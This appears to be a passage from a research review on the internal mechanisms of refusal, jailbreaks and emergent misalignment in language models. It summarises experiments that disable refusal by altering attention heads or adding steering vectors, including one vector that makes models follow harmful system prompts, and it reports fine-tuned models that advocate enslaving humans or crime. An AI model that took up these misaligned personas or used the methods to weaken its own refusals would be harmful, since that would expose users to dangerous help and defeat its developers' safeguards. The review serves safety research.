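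At least part of the drop comes from the eight attention heads that normally contribute most to the refusal direction. These heads usually attend to the request, but with the attack string in place they attended to the string instead and wrote much less along the refusal direction. Suppose a request would contribute 5 if it received all of a head's attention. At 80% attention, the head writes 4. If the string reduces the request's share to 20%, the head writes 1. The head's softmax alone can produce this loss, without any other component acting against the head. Arditi and colleagues studied one string in one model, and they did not restore the attention to see whether refusal returned.

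They measured alignment by cosine similarity, which falls when unrelated content lengthens the vector, even if the component along the refusal direction stays the same. The drop in the eight heads' own outputs is better evidence that the signal itself weakened. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) also uses cosine similarity to study refusal when a model has to answer a multiple-choice question with a letter, so its measurements need to be checked for the same effect.

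### Recognising harm and refusing

Later work found that a single direction does not fully describe refusal. *Minionese* (2026), a study of model safety across languages, summarises two of the main results. Wollschläger and colleagues found in 2025 that many directions, which together form a cone, can each control refusal. In the same year, Zhao and colleagues found one direction for harmfulness at the tokens of the instruction and another for refusal at the tokens after it. Changing one had different effects from changing the other. Under some jailbreaks, the model stopped refusing while its activations still marked the request as harmful.

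*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal, including those made on safety grounds, because the model lacks an ability, or because the request is too vague. Each kind had its own direction, and the safety-related directions were more similar to each other than to the rest. Yet steering along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. The paper's explanation is that all the refusals share a core of features, while other features mainly affect the style of the refusal.

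Lindsey and colleagues found a similar division in Claude 3.5 Haiku when they traced connections between features across many prompts. Some features respond to one particular danger, such as a backdoor in a computer system, mostly in ordinary text. These activate features that respond to many kinds of harmful requests, mainly in chats, which then activate refusal features. Feature dictionaries trained only on ordinary text contained very few refusal features. The researchers suggest that the model learns about separate harms while learning to predict text, and that fine-tuning later connects them to refusal.

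If recognizing a harmful request and refusing it are separate processes, a jailbreak can leave recognition intact and break its connection to refusal. The "safety mechanism" then has at least two parts, and an experiment that changes a model's refusals needs to establish which part it affected.

### Safety heads and continuation heads

*The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* (Deng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct attempt to find the two competing mechanisms. Deng, Yang and colleagues studied an attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that exploits a model's tendency to continue whatever text it has begun. They hypothesized that this tendency, which comes from learning to predict text, competes with the refusals that safety training added.

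The researchers used path patching to find heads that behave differently under the attack, comparing each model's output probabilities with and without a head's altered activity. (The score as they describe it would rank a head that does nothing highest, so they presumably patched in the opposite direction from the one they describe.) In Llama-2, a small number of heads in the middle and late layers stood out. The researchers then set the ten top-ranked heads to zero one at a time. They called a head a safety head if the attack succeeded more often without it, and a continuation head if the attack succeeded less often.

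Next, they multiplied the output of these heads by 5 in Llama-2. The table shows the attack's success rate, as a percentage, on three standard sets of harmful requests.

| Requests | Unchanged | One safety head ×5 | Three safety heads ×5 | One continuation head ×5 | Three continuation heads ×5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 16.0 | 11.7 | 4.4 | 53.9 | 64.2 |
| JailbreakBench | 26.0 | 21.0 | 16.0 | 53.0 | 63.0 |
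| MaliciousInstruct | 58.0 | 41.0 | 16.0 | 88.0 | 92.0 |

The effects are large and have the same sign on all three sets, which is good evidence that the two groups of heads push the reply in opposite directions. Deng and colleagues make the stronger claim that there is an "antagonistic interaction", but the heads' labels provide little evidence for it. Each label is based on the head's effect on attack success, so a safety head opposes the attack by definition, regardless of its effect on the continuation heads.

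Strengthening either group could produce the effects in the table even if the groups did not influence each other. Measuring an interaction would require changing both groups in the same run. Deng and colleagues changed each group separately, and none of these experiments recorded one group's output with the other removed.

They also used the heads to build a defence, which runs the model three times for each token: unchanged, with stronger safety heads, and with stronger continuation heads. It then combines the three sets of logits:

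$$z = z_{\text{base}} + \alpha\,(z_{\text{safety}} - z_{\text{continuation}})$$

This cut attack success on MaliciousInstruct from 58% to 10% in Llama-2 and from 68% to 7% in Qwen. With randomly chosen heads, attack success fell only to 53% and 67%, so the choice of heads matters. In Qwen, the defence also lowered accuracy on a test of instruction following from 72.5% to 61.6%, though a second model trained to imitate the defended one recovered almost all of the lost accuracy. The experimenter strengthens the two groups in separate runs and subtracts the results, so the method would work just as well if the groups had no influence on each other inside the model.

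The label "safety head" also covers two different functions. Deng and colleagues asked the models to reverse their usual replies, accepting harmful requests and refusing harmless ones, so that recognising harm no longer led to a refusal. Setting Llama-2's safety heads to zero lowered the share of harmful requests it identified from 89.0% to 51.5%. In Qwen, the share stayed at 97.1% with the heads at zero and fell to 44.6% when the researchers multiplied them by 5. The Llama-2 heads therefore seem to help recognise harm, which seems to be an earlier step that refusal depends on. The Qwen heads push toward refusing and can overwhelm a correct judgement, so only they look like competitors to continuation.

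The models wrote at most 32 tokens per reply, so the scoring could count an attack as successful when a model began to comply but would have refused a sentence or two later.

### What stays active during an attack

If a jailbreak worked by shutting down everything related to safety, the model should stop recognizing harm when it stops refusing. Yin, Han and Li (2026), in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, checked whether this happens in Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They generated about 10,000 attacks of several kinds and kept only those where the model refused the plain request but complied with the attacked version. That left 378 pairs for Llama-2 and 176 for Llama-3.

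To find the heads that contribute to refusal, one study traced the refusal direction from a middle layer back through the heads' output and value weights. It then measured each head's contribution along the traced direction on harmless, harmful and attacked requests. In each model, about 20 heads that normally respond to harmful requests contributed less under attack. Most of these "compromised" heads are in the first four layers. Another 17 heads in Llama-3 and 19 in Llama-2, mainly in layers 5 to 12, contributed more under attack than without it.

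Lowering the signal from compromised heads was enough to stop most refusals. Without intervention, the models refused almost all plain harmful requests. When the researchers subtracted part of the traced direction from the outputs of eight compromised heads, Llama-3 complied with 95.0% of these requests and Llama-2 with 81.6%. Altering about 20 random heads instead produced compliance rates of 4.0% and 10.2%. Yin and colleagues note that real attacks may also work in other ways.

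The claim that harm features stay active needs care, because the researchers defined the robust heads by their strong activity under attack. Measurements from later in the network are more informative. In Llama-2, the average size of the refusal-related activity in the middle layers was 0.397 for plain harmful requests, 0.222 under attack, and 0.181 under attack with the robust heads suppressed. The attack reduced this activity by 44%, compared with 28% in Llama-3, and the robust heads in Llama-2 supported only part of what remained. These averages ignore sign, so a head that pushed against refusal would also count as active.

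Better evidence comes from a detector that reads activations and needs no training. On a set of adversarial requests, the detector separated harmful from harmless inputs with a score of 0.907, where 1 would be perfect, while Qwen-7B's own refusals scored 0.483. The network therefore still contains much of the information that a request is harmful when the model fails to act on it, as Zhao and colleagues had also found.

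Yin and colleagues divided each head's contribution among the tokens it attends to. The words of the harmful request had similar effects on both groups of heads. The words that the attack adds lowered the compromised heads' contribution by about 1.5 standard deviations and raised the robust heads' contribution by about as much.

This is the closest any of these studies comes to showing what weakens the refusal signal. A head's output is a sum over tokens, and the attack's words contribute negative terms to it, as the MLP contributed −3 in the example of plain opposition, so this is not one mechanism inhibiting another. The robust heads are also unlikely to be responsible, since most of them come after most of the compromised heads and computation only runs forward. The compromised heads could influence the robust ones, but Yin and colleagues leave the pathways between the two groups to future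 work.

### Does redirected attention decide the outcome?

The shift of attention that Arditi and colleagues saw suggests that jailbreaks work because the attack text draws the model's attention away from the request. Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) tried to confirm a version of this explanation in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* but found little support for it.

The researchers combined harmful requests with several kinds of attack text, and with harmless framing, in three models with seven or eight billion parameters. The attack text drew attention away from the request about equally whether the model then complied or refused. How widely heads spread their attention, and how much of it stayed on nearby tokens, also didn't distinguish compliance from refusal.

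The two studies don't quite contradict each other. Arditi and colleagues examined the eight heads that write most to the refusal direction, while Gautam and colleagues mostly compared layer averages, which could hide a change in eight heads. Arditi and colleagues also compared a successful attack with random text, not with failed runs of the same attack. Redirected attention may be necessary but not sufficient for an attack to succeed.

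In a second experiment, Gautam and colleagues kept the prompt and the attack fixed and sampled 100 replies from each of three models. For Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B, a simple classifier could predict from activations during the first ten tokens whether the reply would comply. It did much worse for Mistral-7B, where one outcome was rare. Each model's activations were identical across its 100 runs until it sampled the first token, so the classifier must have relied on differences that came from the tokens already sampled. This result fits a process in which small differences in the opening words lead the model to comply or refuse, and it gives no evidence of a contest that is settled before the model begins to write.

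The researchers also multiplied the outputs of important individual attention heads by 0.5, 1.5 or 2, or slightly shifted where those heads attended. These changes had weak and inconsistent effects. Removing the same heads completely, however, reduced compliance with harmful requests and barely changed replies to harmless ones.

This is a reason for caution about Deng and colleagues' results, in which changing a head's strength changed attack success fairly smoothly. They used a different attack and different models from Gautam and colleagues, and they scaled heads by a factor of up to 5, well beyond the range Gautam and colleagues tried. If a head's influence grows unevenly with its strength, its effect at five times its normal output is a poor guide to its contribution at normal strength. The results from zeroing heads are more reliable, since zeroing removes only what the head normally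 contributes.

### A refusal delayed until the end of a sentence

Lindsey and colleagues studied how Haiku's reply unfolded during one partly successful attack. The attack disguised a request for instructions to make a weapon by giving only clues to the weapon's name, which Haiku had to work out. Haiku wrote the name, began to comply, and then refused in its second sentence.

When the request is stated plainly, features for the weapon and for making it together activate features for dangerous requests. These activate features for harmful requests in general, which lead to a refusal. When the request was disguised, the attribution graph showed that Haiku produced the weapon's name piece by piece. Separate features each raised the score of one part, and none represented the whole word, so at that stage there was nothing to trigger a refusal.

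Haiku could have refused once the name was part of the text, but it did not. The two most relevant features for harmful requests reached only about 30% and 10% of their activity on the plain request. Haiku seemed to represent the weapon and the request for instructions without connecting them. To test this, the researchers activated a feature for making the weapon at the position of the weapon's name, at ten times the level it reached later in the reply. Features for harmful requests then became active and Haiku could refuse immediately, so the connection that had failed was one that normally activates these features. Activating features for the weapon in general never raised the chance of refusal above 6%.

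Haiku next restated the request in its own words, and the features for making the weapon rose to about 80% of their level on the plain request. The researchers describe competing tendencies at this point to refuse and to finish the explanation. Haiku had a 5% chance of starting a refusal here, about 3 logits short of even odds. A word or so later, it still broke off the explanation in about 30% of continuations. After the first specific detail, it almost always continued to the end of the clause or sentence. When the sentence ended, it refused, beginning with "However".

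An unfinished sentence could delay a refusal by inhibiting the refusal features. It could also do so through the softmax alone, because grammar raises the scores of words that fit the sentence, which makes the opening words of a refusal less probable even if their own scores stay the same. A third possibility is that starting a new sentence activates something that refusal needs.

The interventions narrow this down only slightly. The researchers set to zero some features that become active at the start of a sentence. When they held attention patterns fixed, Haiku still refused and only dropped the "However", but when they let attention change, it kept complying. The start of a sentence therefore affects refusal mainly by changing where heads attend, which attribution graphs leave out. This favours the third possibility, but the other two remain open without the missing attention circuit.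 Haiku complied for longer in a variant of the attack that kept it from ending its sentence, as expected under all three possibilities.

The graph did contain one clear case of opposition, between two ways of refusing. Some refusal features lowered the score of "However" while raising that of "I", the first word of a direct refusal. These edges end at output tokens, so they are not evidence that one set of refusal features suppresses the other.

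### The attack that failed

Anthropic's follow-up, published a month later, was about an attack that spelled out the weapon's name more openly. Haiku refused at once. The researchers had expected the disguise to weaken the refusal without defeating it, but the graph suggested that Haiku was refusing for a different reason. Features for the weapon fed directly into features for harmful requests, and features for making it played almost no part.

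If so, changing the request from making the weapon to detecting it should make no difference. Haiku did refuse the harmless version, and its first sentence wrongly implied that the user had asked how to make the weapon. Haiku normally answers questions about detecting such a weapon, so the disguise had made it more likely to refuse, although its replies to the original requests looked just like a weakened version of the normal behaviour. The graph did not explain the increase, because most of the input to the harmful-request features came from error terms, which represent the part of the computation that the features fail to capture.

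In the mistaken sentence, grammatical pressure favoured refusal. Once Haiku had begun to say that it does not provide something, the sentence had to name something harmful. Strongly suppressing the refusal features made the features for the word "making" inactive, and Haiku instead named detection, the actual subject. Suppressing the features for the weapon's name reduced the same "making" features to 1% of their normal activity, and Haiku declined to help with something unrelated. Since both interventions reduced the activity of the "making" features, the refusal features and the weapon-name features had both been activating them.

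The same pressure can therefore prolong either compliance or refusal, depending on which the model began first. It is unlikely to be a mechanism that competes with refusal specifically, because it strengthens whatever is already in the text, much as copying does in the experiments on contradictory prompts.

### Inhibition or lost support?

A refusal can fail because something inhibits it or because it never receives its usual input. Most of the evidence points to lost input. In Qwen 1.8B, the heads that normally carry the refusal signal attended to something other than the request. In Haiku, the model had not yet connected the features that would have triggered a refusal. In the two Llama models, words added by the attack cancelled part of the signal inside early heads, and artificially lowering that signal was enough to produce compliance. The Llama result comes closest to inhibition, but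 the user's text caused the cancellation, and the researchers did not find a compliance mechanism that acts against refusal in this way.

By contrast, when Haiku recognises a name, its known-answer features do inhibit the features for declining. Nobody has reported a comparable pair for harmful requests. The safety and continuation heads identified by Deng and colleagues would be good candidates for a test, which would remove the continuation heads during an attack and record the safety heads' output, then do the reverse. Competing objectives are well supported as a description of how developers train these models, but for harmful requests, studies of the models' internals have so far shown only opposition between circuits, not inhibition of one by another.

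## Fine-tuning experiments on persona features

Unlike a jailbreak, which works through the prompt, fine-tuning changes a model's weights by briefly training it further on chosen examples. Its effects can spread far beyond the subject of those examples. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, on 6,000 programming requests paired with replies that contained security flaws. The resulting model also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, and it argued for enslaving humans. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

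Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI by training models on wrong advice in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. Correct advice in the same subjects did not cause it. When they asked a model trained on bad car advice for quick ways to make money, it suggested robbing a bank. The two pieces of advice have little in common except the kind of person who would give them. Wang and colleagues propose that the training strengthens persona features, which represent kinds of speaker the model learned to imitate from its original training text.

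### The toxic persona

To find these features, Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4o's activations before and after fine-tuning. They used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features, which they had trained on the base model's middle layer, so its features reflect what GPT-4o represented before it became a chat model. They ran the original model and nine misaligned ones on 44 prompts that often bring out misaligned replies, and selected the 1,000 features whose average activity rose most. They then steered the original GPT-4o with each feature and counted the misaligned replies. For the 40 features with the strongest effects, they looked for the highest steering strength that left no more than 10% of replies incoherent, and they kept the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment.

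The most effective of the ten features is the "toxic persona". It is most active on quotations from morally questionable people in web text, and on jailbreaks and offensive passages in chats. Its direction favours words such as "killing" and "executions", and steering with it makes GPT-4o answer like a cartoon villain.

To test whether the feature represents a character or merely nasty content, Wang and colleagues compared jailbreaks that describe a rule-breaking character for the model to play with jailbreaks that use other tricks. The feature's peak activity separated the two groups with a score of 0.93, where 1 is perfect, and separated the character jailbreaks from harmless prompts with a score of 0.96. These results favour the character interpretation, though a detailed description of a villain probably also contains more unpleasant language than other jailbreaks do.

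Steering against the toxic persona feature made the misaligned models behave better. The average change in its activity also separated every misaligned model in the main comparison from every aligned one. The other nine features mostly concern sarcasm and fiction, and they control different kinds of misbehaviour. Raising the toxic persona feature led to more recommendations of illegal acts but no more factual errors, while raising a satire feature caused factual errors.

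The feature was also clearly more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, but misaligned replies appeared only once about 25% were bad for health advice and 75% for code. Competition would produce this pattern if the toxic persona grew stronger until it outweighed the assistant's usual behaviour, but so would a single mechanism that has little effect on the chosen words until it passes a threshold.

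The insecure-code model recovered quickly. After 35 steps of further training on secure code, a little over a hundred examples, only 0.1% of its replies were misaligned. Training on correct health advice worked nearly as well, with 0.5% of replies misaligned. But after the health advice, the toxic persona feature stayed above its original level, and the model was more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. Training on a different subject seems to have hidden part of the change instead of reversing it. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also found very fast recovery at first, but traced it largely to differences in reply length in the training data. With lengths matched, models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment.

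Training with rewards can produce the same effect as training on examples. Wang and colleagues trained o3-mini, a model that writes out its reasoning, with a grader that rewarded wrong answers. The model became broadly misaligned, and its reasoning sometimes mentioned taking on another character, such as a "bad boy persona". A reward carries much less information than a written reply, so they suggest that this training draws on something the model already represents. That fits shard theory's claim that reward strengthens computations that are already running. But training on examples has the same effect, so the result is not specific to shard theory. The feature comparisons were also all on GPT-4o, so they do not show which features the rewards strengthened in o3-mini.

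### Traits as directions

Researchers have also looked for such directions without a sparse autoencoder. According to Wang and colleagues, Soligo and colleagues (2025) built a vector from misaligned and aligned replies by subtracting averages, the method that produced the refusal direction. Adding the vector made an aligned model misaligned, and removing it from several differently trained models made them more aligned. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) describes building such a vector from a fine-tuned model and adding it at every token position in a separate model.

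Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) used the term "persona vectors" for directions that represent character traits. They found that training can shift a model along these directions, often in ways its developers did not intend, and that steering with the vectors can reduce emergent misalignment.

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar method to 275 roles, from "consultant" to "ghost", in three open models. The main axis of variation ran from fantastical characters to roles like the default assistant, and the default assistant itself sat close to the second end. Pushing a model away from that end made it more willing to take on other identities. The same axis appeared in the one base model examined this way, so chat training probably did not create it.

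A one-dimensional scale of this kind makes personas appear to compete even if they don't, because any move toward "ghost" is by definition a move away from "assistant". It also leaves out much of the variation between roles. Lu and colleagues needed between 4 and 19 dimensions to capture 70% of it.

### The same pattern in four open models

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) checked whether OpenAI's findings extend to models that anyone can inspect. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B on subtly harmful medical, legal and security advice. They also trained a separate version of each model on good advice in the same subjects, to separate the effect of harmful advice from that of the subject. The models trained on harmful advice gave misaligned replies 17% to 35% of the time, compared with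 at most 0.4% for those trained on good advice.

In all four models, the harmful training raised features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play. It lowered features for refusal, responses to a crisis, empathetic language and the model's identity as an assistant. Most of the features that changed had no obvious connection to alignment, so Vetter and colleagues used feature descriptions to pick 126 promising ones, then steered the well-behaved models with each. About a fifth of these features produced misaligned replies, while randomly chosen features that had changed just as much almost never did.

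They also realigned the misaligned models by steering, either lowering a feature that causes misalignment or raising one that the harmful training had weakened. The table shows the feature that most strongly misaligned each model, and one case where steering realigned the version trained on medical advice.

| Model | Feature raised in the well-behaved model | Misaligned replies | Change to the misaligned medical model | Misaligned replies before and after |
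|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | Harmful jailbreak persona | 62.1% | Lowering "AI colonization briefing" | 35.0% → 4.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Prescriptive gender morality | 35.0% | Raising "polite uncertainty markers" | 27.5% → 1.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Propagandistic praise | 24.6% | Raising "assistant role claims" | 22.9% → 1.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Machiavellian strategist | 16.3% | Raising "safety consent warning" | 20.7% → 2.5% |

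A single feature in Gemma 3 caused more misalignment than any of the fine-tuning did, though perhaps only because the experimenters increased it so much. The amount a feature rose in training did not predict how well it worked for steering. In Qwen and Gemma 2, lowering the feature that caused the most misalignment did not reliably realign the models, so fine-tuning probably misaligned them largely through other features.

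### Villains on the web

If these features existed before fine-tuning, the original training text must have produced them. The developers of the four models have not published that text, so Vetter and colleagues used a million web pages from an open collection as a stand-in. For each of 23 features that could cause misalignment, they ranked the pages by the feature's average activity. Gemma 3's jailbreak persona feature responded most to pages about dark fictional characters. Other features responded to accounts of domination and abuse, or to mockery and cynicism on almost any topic. Many of the pages were opinion blogs and fan sites.

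The ranking shows what the features respond to, but it can't show that such pages created them. Testing this directly would have required adding or removing the pages during the original training, which was too expensive. The researchers instead fine-tuned each model on the 1,000 top pages for one of its features. That feature became more active in 21 of 23 cases.

Vetter and colleagues edited the pages for three of the features into replies to suitable questions, but training on these mostly made the models incoherent and did not produce emergent misalignment. The highest rate of misaligned replies was 4.6%, in a model that was incoherent 32% of the time. When another model wrote new questions and answers based on the same pages, the rate in Gemma 3 reached 10.4%, with incoherence just under 10%. Questions and answers based on random pages produced a rate of 4.0%. Both the villainous content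 and its form therefore affect the rate of misaligned replies. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may connect an existing persona to the assistant's role instead of creating a new one. They could not tell whether the question-and-answer format or the machine-written style makes that connection.

### Does one persona feature lower another?

Jailbreak features rise and assistant features fall, so the two could be described as competing. OpenAI's December 2025 follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, takes this idea furthest. It examines the GPT-4o features that fell most after training on bad advice. The one that fell furthest, which OpenAI calls the "assistant persona", is normally very active on the marker that opens each assistant reply. Raising it again brought misaligned replies below 1% in every misaligned model, and incoherent replies were also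 below 1%.

In the title, "suppress" refers to behaviour. The assistant feature makes misaligned replies rarer, which plain opposition would also do.

Training can also raise one feature and lower the other without any connection between them. Let $t$ be the activity of the toxic persona, $a$ the activity of the assistant persona, and $L$ the loss on the bad advice. If training could adjust the two activities directly, a small step of size $\eta$ would change them by

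$$\Delta t = -\eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial t} \qquad \Delta a = -\eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial a}$$

If increasing $t$ makes the bad advice easier to predict and increasing $a$ makes it harder, then fine-tuning raises $t$ and lowers $a$ for separate reasons. Inhibition would mean something like $a = a_0 - wt$, with a positive $w$. If $w$ were 0.5, raising $t$ by 4 would immediately lower $a$ by 2, without any training.

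Wang and colleagues tested the half of this account that concerns $t$. When they steered the original GPT-4o toward the toxic persona, its prediction loss fell on every training set of bad advice and rose on almost every training set of good advice. Fine-tuning on bad advice therefore directly favors a stronger toxic persona, regardless of how the assistant features change. There is no matching result for the assistant persona.

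OpenAI measured both features at the same middle layer, so neither can inhibit the other within a single forward pass. An inhibitory path would have to start from a representation of one persona in an earlier layer or end at a representation of the other in a later layer.

Many of the assistant features that were best at repairing misaligned models did little to misalign the original GPT-4o when lowered. This is some evidence against the idea that the assistant persona suppresses an always-present toxic persona, as Haiku's known-answer features suppress its default refusal. If it did, lowering the assistant features should activate the toxic persona. The result does not exclude a weaker link that matters only once fine-tuning has made the toxic persona active.

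### The closest test so far

Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) came closest to testing for such a link in *Many Are My Names*. They compared Gemma-3-4B's usual replies with its replies when playing a janitor, a teacher, a factory robot or a dog. Steering against 11 of 92 narrative features, which make the model's writing more vivid and literary, also brought the Assistant back, for instance commenting on how it would play the part. Steering against 4 of 15 features associated with the Assistant made the writing more like a story.

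Danilov and colleagues then measured the effect inside the network. They defined a line from the model's average state as the Assistant to its average state in the four roles. They steered with one feature at a time on a fixed set of prompts and recorded how far the state in later layers moved along that line. Some movement would occur even if no later component responded, because the steering direction may itself point partly along the line. If the cosine similarity between the two directions is 0.3, adding a vector of length 10 moves the state by 3 along the line. They estimated this passive movement from random features and subtracted it.

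Raising any of the 11 narrative features still moved later layers toward the roles, and lowering it moved them toward the Assistant. At the layer where each feature's effect was largest, the gap between raising and lowering it was 1.0 to 3.7 times the standard deviation for random features. The Assistant features had weaker and less consistent effects. Later layers therefore respond to persona-related features within a single pass, but mainly to the narrative ones.

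The later layers may have added more of the role without reducing anything that belongs to the Assistant, so movement along the line between the two doesn't show that the Assistant was suppressed. The features suggest that much of the Assistant remains. A feature that makes the model validate the user's emotions was active in at least 99.5% of samples for the Assistant and all four roles. If the roles excluded the Assistant, such features would have been inactive. However, none of the roles was malicious, and a toxic persona might conflict with the Assistant's traits more than a janitor does.

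Researchers could settle the question for emergent misalignment by running the original chat model twice on the same prompts and replies. In the second run, they would raise the toxic persona feature by as much as fine-tuning had raised it, then measure the assistant features in later layers, correcting for overlap between directions as Danilov and colleagues did. If those features fell more than they do with random directions of the same size, the toxic persona would be inhibiting them; otherwise, training probably moved the two separately. Raising the assistant persona and measuring the toxic features would test the reverse direction, and repeating both tests in the misaligned model would show whether fine-tuning had built a link.

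The text has to stay fixed because cruel words in the model's reply could lower the assistant features on their own. OpenAI's autoencoder is another possible source of error because it keeps only the 64 most active features at each token. Raising one feature can push another off the list even if the model has not suppressed it. None of these studies reports such an experiment for a misaligned persona.

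### One direction, or several?

If emergent misalignment is movement along one general direction, as the vector of Soligo and colleagues suggests, the toxic and assistant personas may not be competing. A rise in one and a fall in the other could be two descriptions of the same change. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) adds some support. In three misaligned versions of Qwen2.5-3B, attention heads in some of the same positions mattered for the behaviour. Replacing the outputs of five heads in each version with their outputs in the base model reduced misaligned replies more than doing the same for other heads in the same layers.

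But one direction does not explain the variety of the results. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) measured eight kinds of misbehaviour in 8 models after training on 13 datasets. Models with similar overall rates could misbehave in very different ways. Of the three strongest features in Gemma 2, one produced demands for worship, another rigid rules for men and women, and the third calls to mass action. Averaging many misaligned replies would blend such features into a single vector that could still steer a model effectively. The general direction therefore probably captures what misaligned models have in common but is unlikely to show how many distinct features contribute to their misbehaviour.

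*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) proposes instead that narrow fine-tuning wears away the alignment a model already has, which would explain the loss of refusal and safety features without a new persona. This fits less well with results from a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had never trained to refuse harmful requests. It became about as misaligned as the ordinary version, although it had much less safety training to lose. Some misaligned replies may also need no special explanation. *Position* (2026), a critique of research in this area, reports misalignment rates of 5.9% and 4.5% after training on harmless data about unusual tastes. These are well below Vetter and colleagues' rates but similar to some of the smaller effects in the literature.

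Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, argue that bad training also damages a model's ability to keep characters apart. They had four models answer a questionnaire about morality as each of 100 characters. After training on insecure code, GPT-4o chose the most extreme ratings 73% of the time, compared with 19% before and 48% after training on secure code. In Qwen3-235B, the activations for different characters also varied along fewer directions after the insecure training, most clearly in the last layers. If they are right, assistant features could weaken because the model no longer distinguishes its characters well, without another persona suppressing them. The controls limit how much this can explain, because a character's repeated answers became 60% less stable even after training on secure code, compared with 75% after insecure code.

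## Representations of values and goals

A persona feature represents a kind of speaker, who may hold many values. To test whether values compete, researchers need to identify individual values inside a language model and change them one at a time, which few have tried. Most researchers who study value conflicts give models dilemmas and infer their priorities from their choices. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) surveys several such studies.

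Much of this research relies on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of ten basic human values, which form a circle. Neighbouring values, such as benevolence and universalism, have compatible goals, and values on opposite sides conflict. Power and achievement are opposite benevolence and universalism, while self-direction and stimulation are opposite security, conformity and tradition. (The tenth value, hedonism, conflicts mainly with conformity and tradition.)

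Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, gave ten models dilemmas built on 12 pairs of opposed values. In 93 of 100 combinations of model and value, the model expressed the value most when the prompt favored it, less when the prompt was neutral, and least when the prompt favored the opposing value. A single policy of following instructions would produce the same pattern, so the choices alone can't show whether anything inside the model competes.

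### Value vectors and value neurons

In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, Han, Lim and colleagues (2026) looked for Schwartz's ten values in the activations of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 chat models. They wanted to know whether a model uses the same mechanism to express a value unprompted, which they call intrinsic expression, as it does when a system prompt tells it to express one.

Han and colleagues took 26,334 questions from real conversations and collected replies with no system prompt, then with one that told the model to hold a particular value. GPT-4o-mini sorted the replies by whether they expressed the value. For each value, condition and layer, they then took the difference between the two groups' average activations as the value vector, much as Arditi and colleagues had found the refusal direction. This comparison is less controlled, because replies in the two groups can answer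 different questions. In the example for achievement, one reply explains how to earn a higher salary and the other how to stop measuring self-worth by productivity. The achievement vector may therefore partly represent the topic of careers and pay.

Value neurons are the MLP neurons whose output weights point most strongly into the plane containing a value's intrinsic and prompted vectors. Han and colleagues call a neuron shared if its direction in that plane is within 30 degrees of the main axis common to both vectors, and unique to either the intrinsic or the prompted mechanism if it is within 30 degrees of the axis separating them.

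The intrinsic and prompted vectors overlapped at every layer, and much of their effect came from the overlap. On a six-point questionnaire in English, adding the intrinsic vector to Qwen2.5-7B raised the target value's score by an average of 1.86 points, but by only 0.23 after the researchers removed the part it shares with the prompted vector. The prompted vector raised the score by 2.44 points, and by 1.31 without the shared part. Amplifying shared neurons also had a larger effect (1.28 points) than amplifying neurons unique to the intrinsic mechanism (0.03) or the prompted one (0.66).

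The extra strength of the prompted vectors seems to have little to do with values. The difference between the prompted and intrinsic vectors pointed in a similar direction for all ten values. When Han and colleagues added the average difference to Llama 3.1 8B, system prompts that encouraged it to fulfil harmful requests succeeded 97.2% of the time on one test, up from 13.3%. This direction apparently makes the model more likely to follow its system prompt, whatever the prompt contains. A prompted value may therefore win a conflict because the model is following an instruction.

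### Does strengthening one value weaken its opposite?

Han and colleagues also compared the shared directions of the ten values using principal component analysis, which finds the axes along which a set of vectors varies most. The first two axes captured 72.5% of the variation. Plotted on these axes, the values roughly formed Schwartz's circle, with benevolence and achievement far apart.

Benevolence and achievement can appear on opposite sides of the circle even if pushing a model toward one also pushes it toward the other, because principal component analysis normally begins by subtracting the average of all the vectors. Suppose the benevolence vector is (3, 1) and the achievement vector is (3, −1). Their average is (3, 0), and after subtracting it the two vectors point in opposite directions. But the original vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.8, so adding one to the model's activations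 would also strengthen the other. The circle might also reflect what the words mean. Texts about tradition and texts about novelty differ in content, and a model could represent that difference without favouring either.

In their main steering results, Han and colleagues report scores only for the value they strengthened, not for the values opposite it. Their dilemmas force a choice, but the judge compared steered and unsteered replies only on the target value. Even a fall in the opposite value's score would be hard to interpret. In one dilemma, a team leader must decide whether to require overtime from an employee who has problems at home. A reply that gives the employee time off will probably score higher on benevolence and lower on achievement, even if no mechanism for benevolence has inhibited one for achievement.

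*Are the Values of LLMs Structurally Aligned with Humans?* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured side effects on other values. The researchers gave Gemma-2B and Llama 3 8B a questionnaire covering 17 values, and made a single sparse autoencoder feature 100 times stronger on the words "your values" in the prompt. This changed about four values on average in each model. Assigning the model a role, such as an energy manager with a certain personality type, changed an average of 14.6 values in Gemma and 7.7 in Llama.

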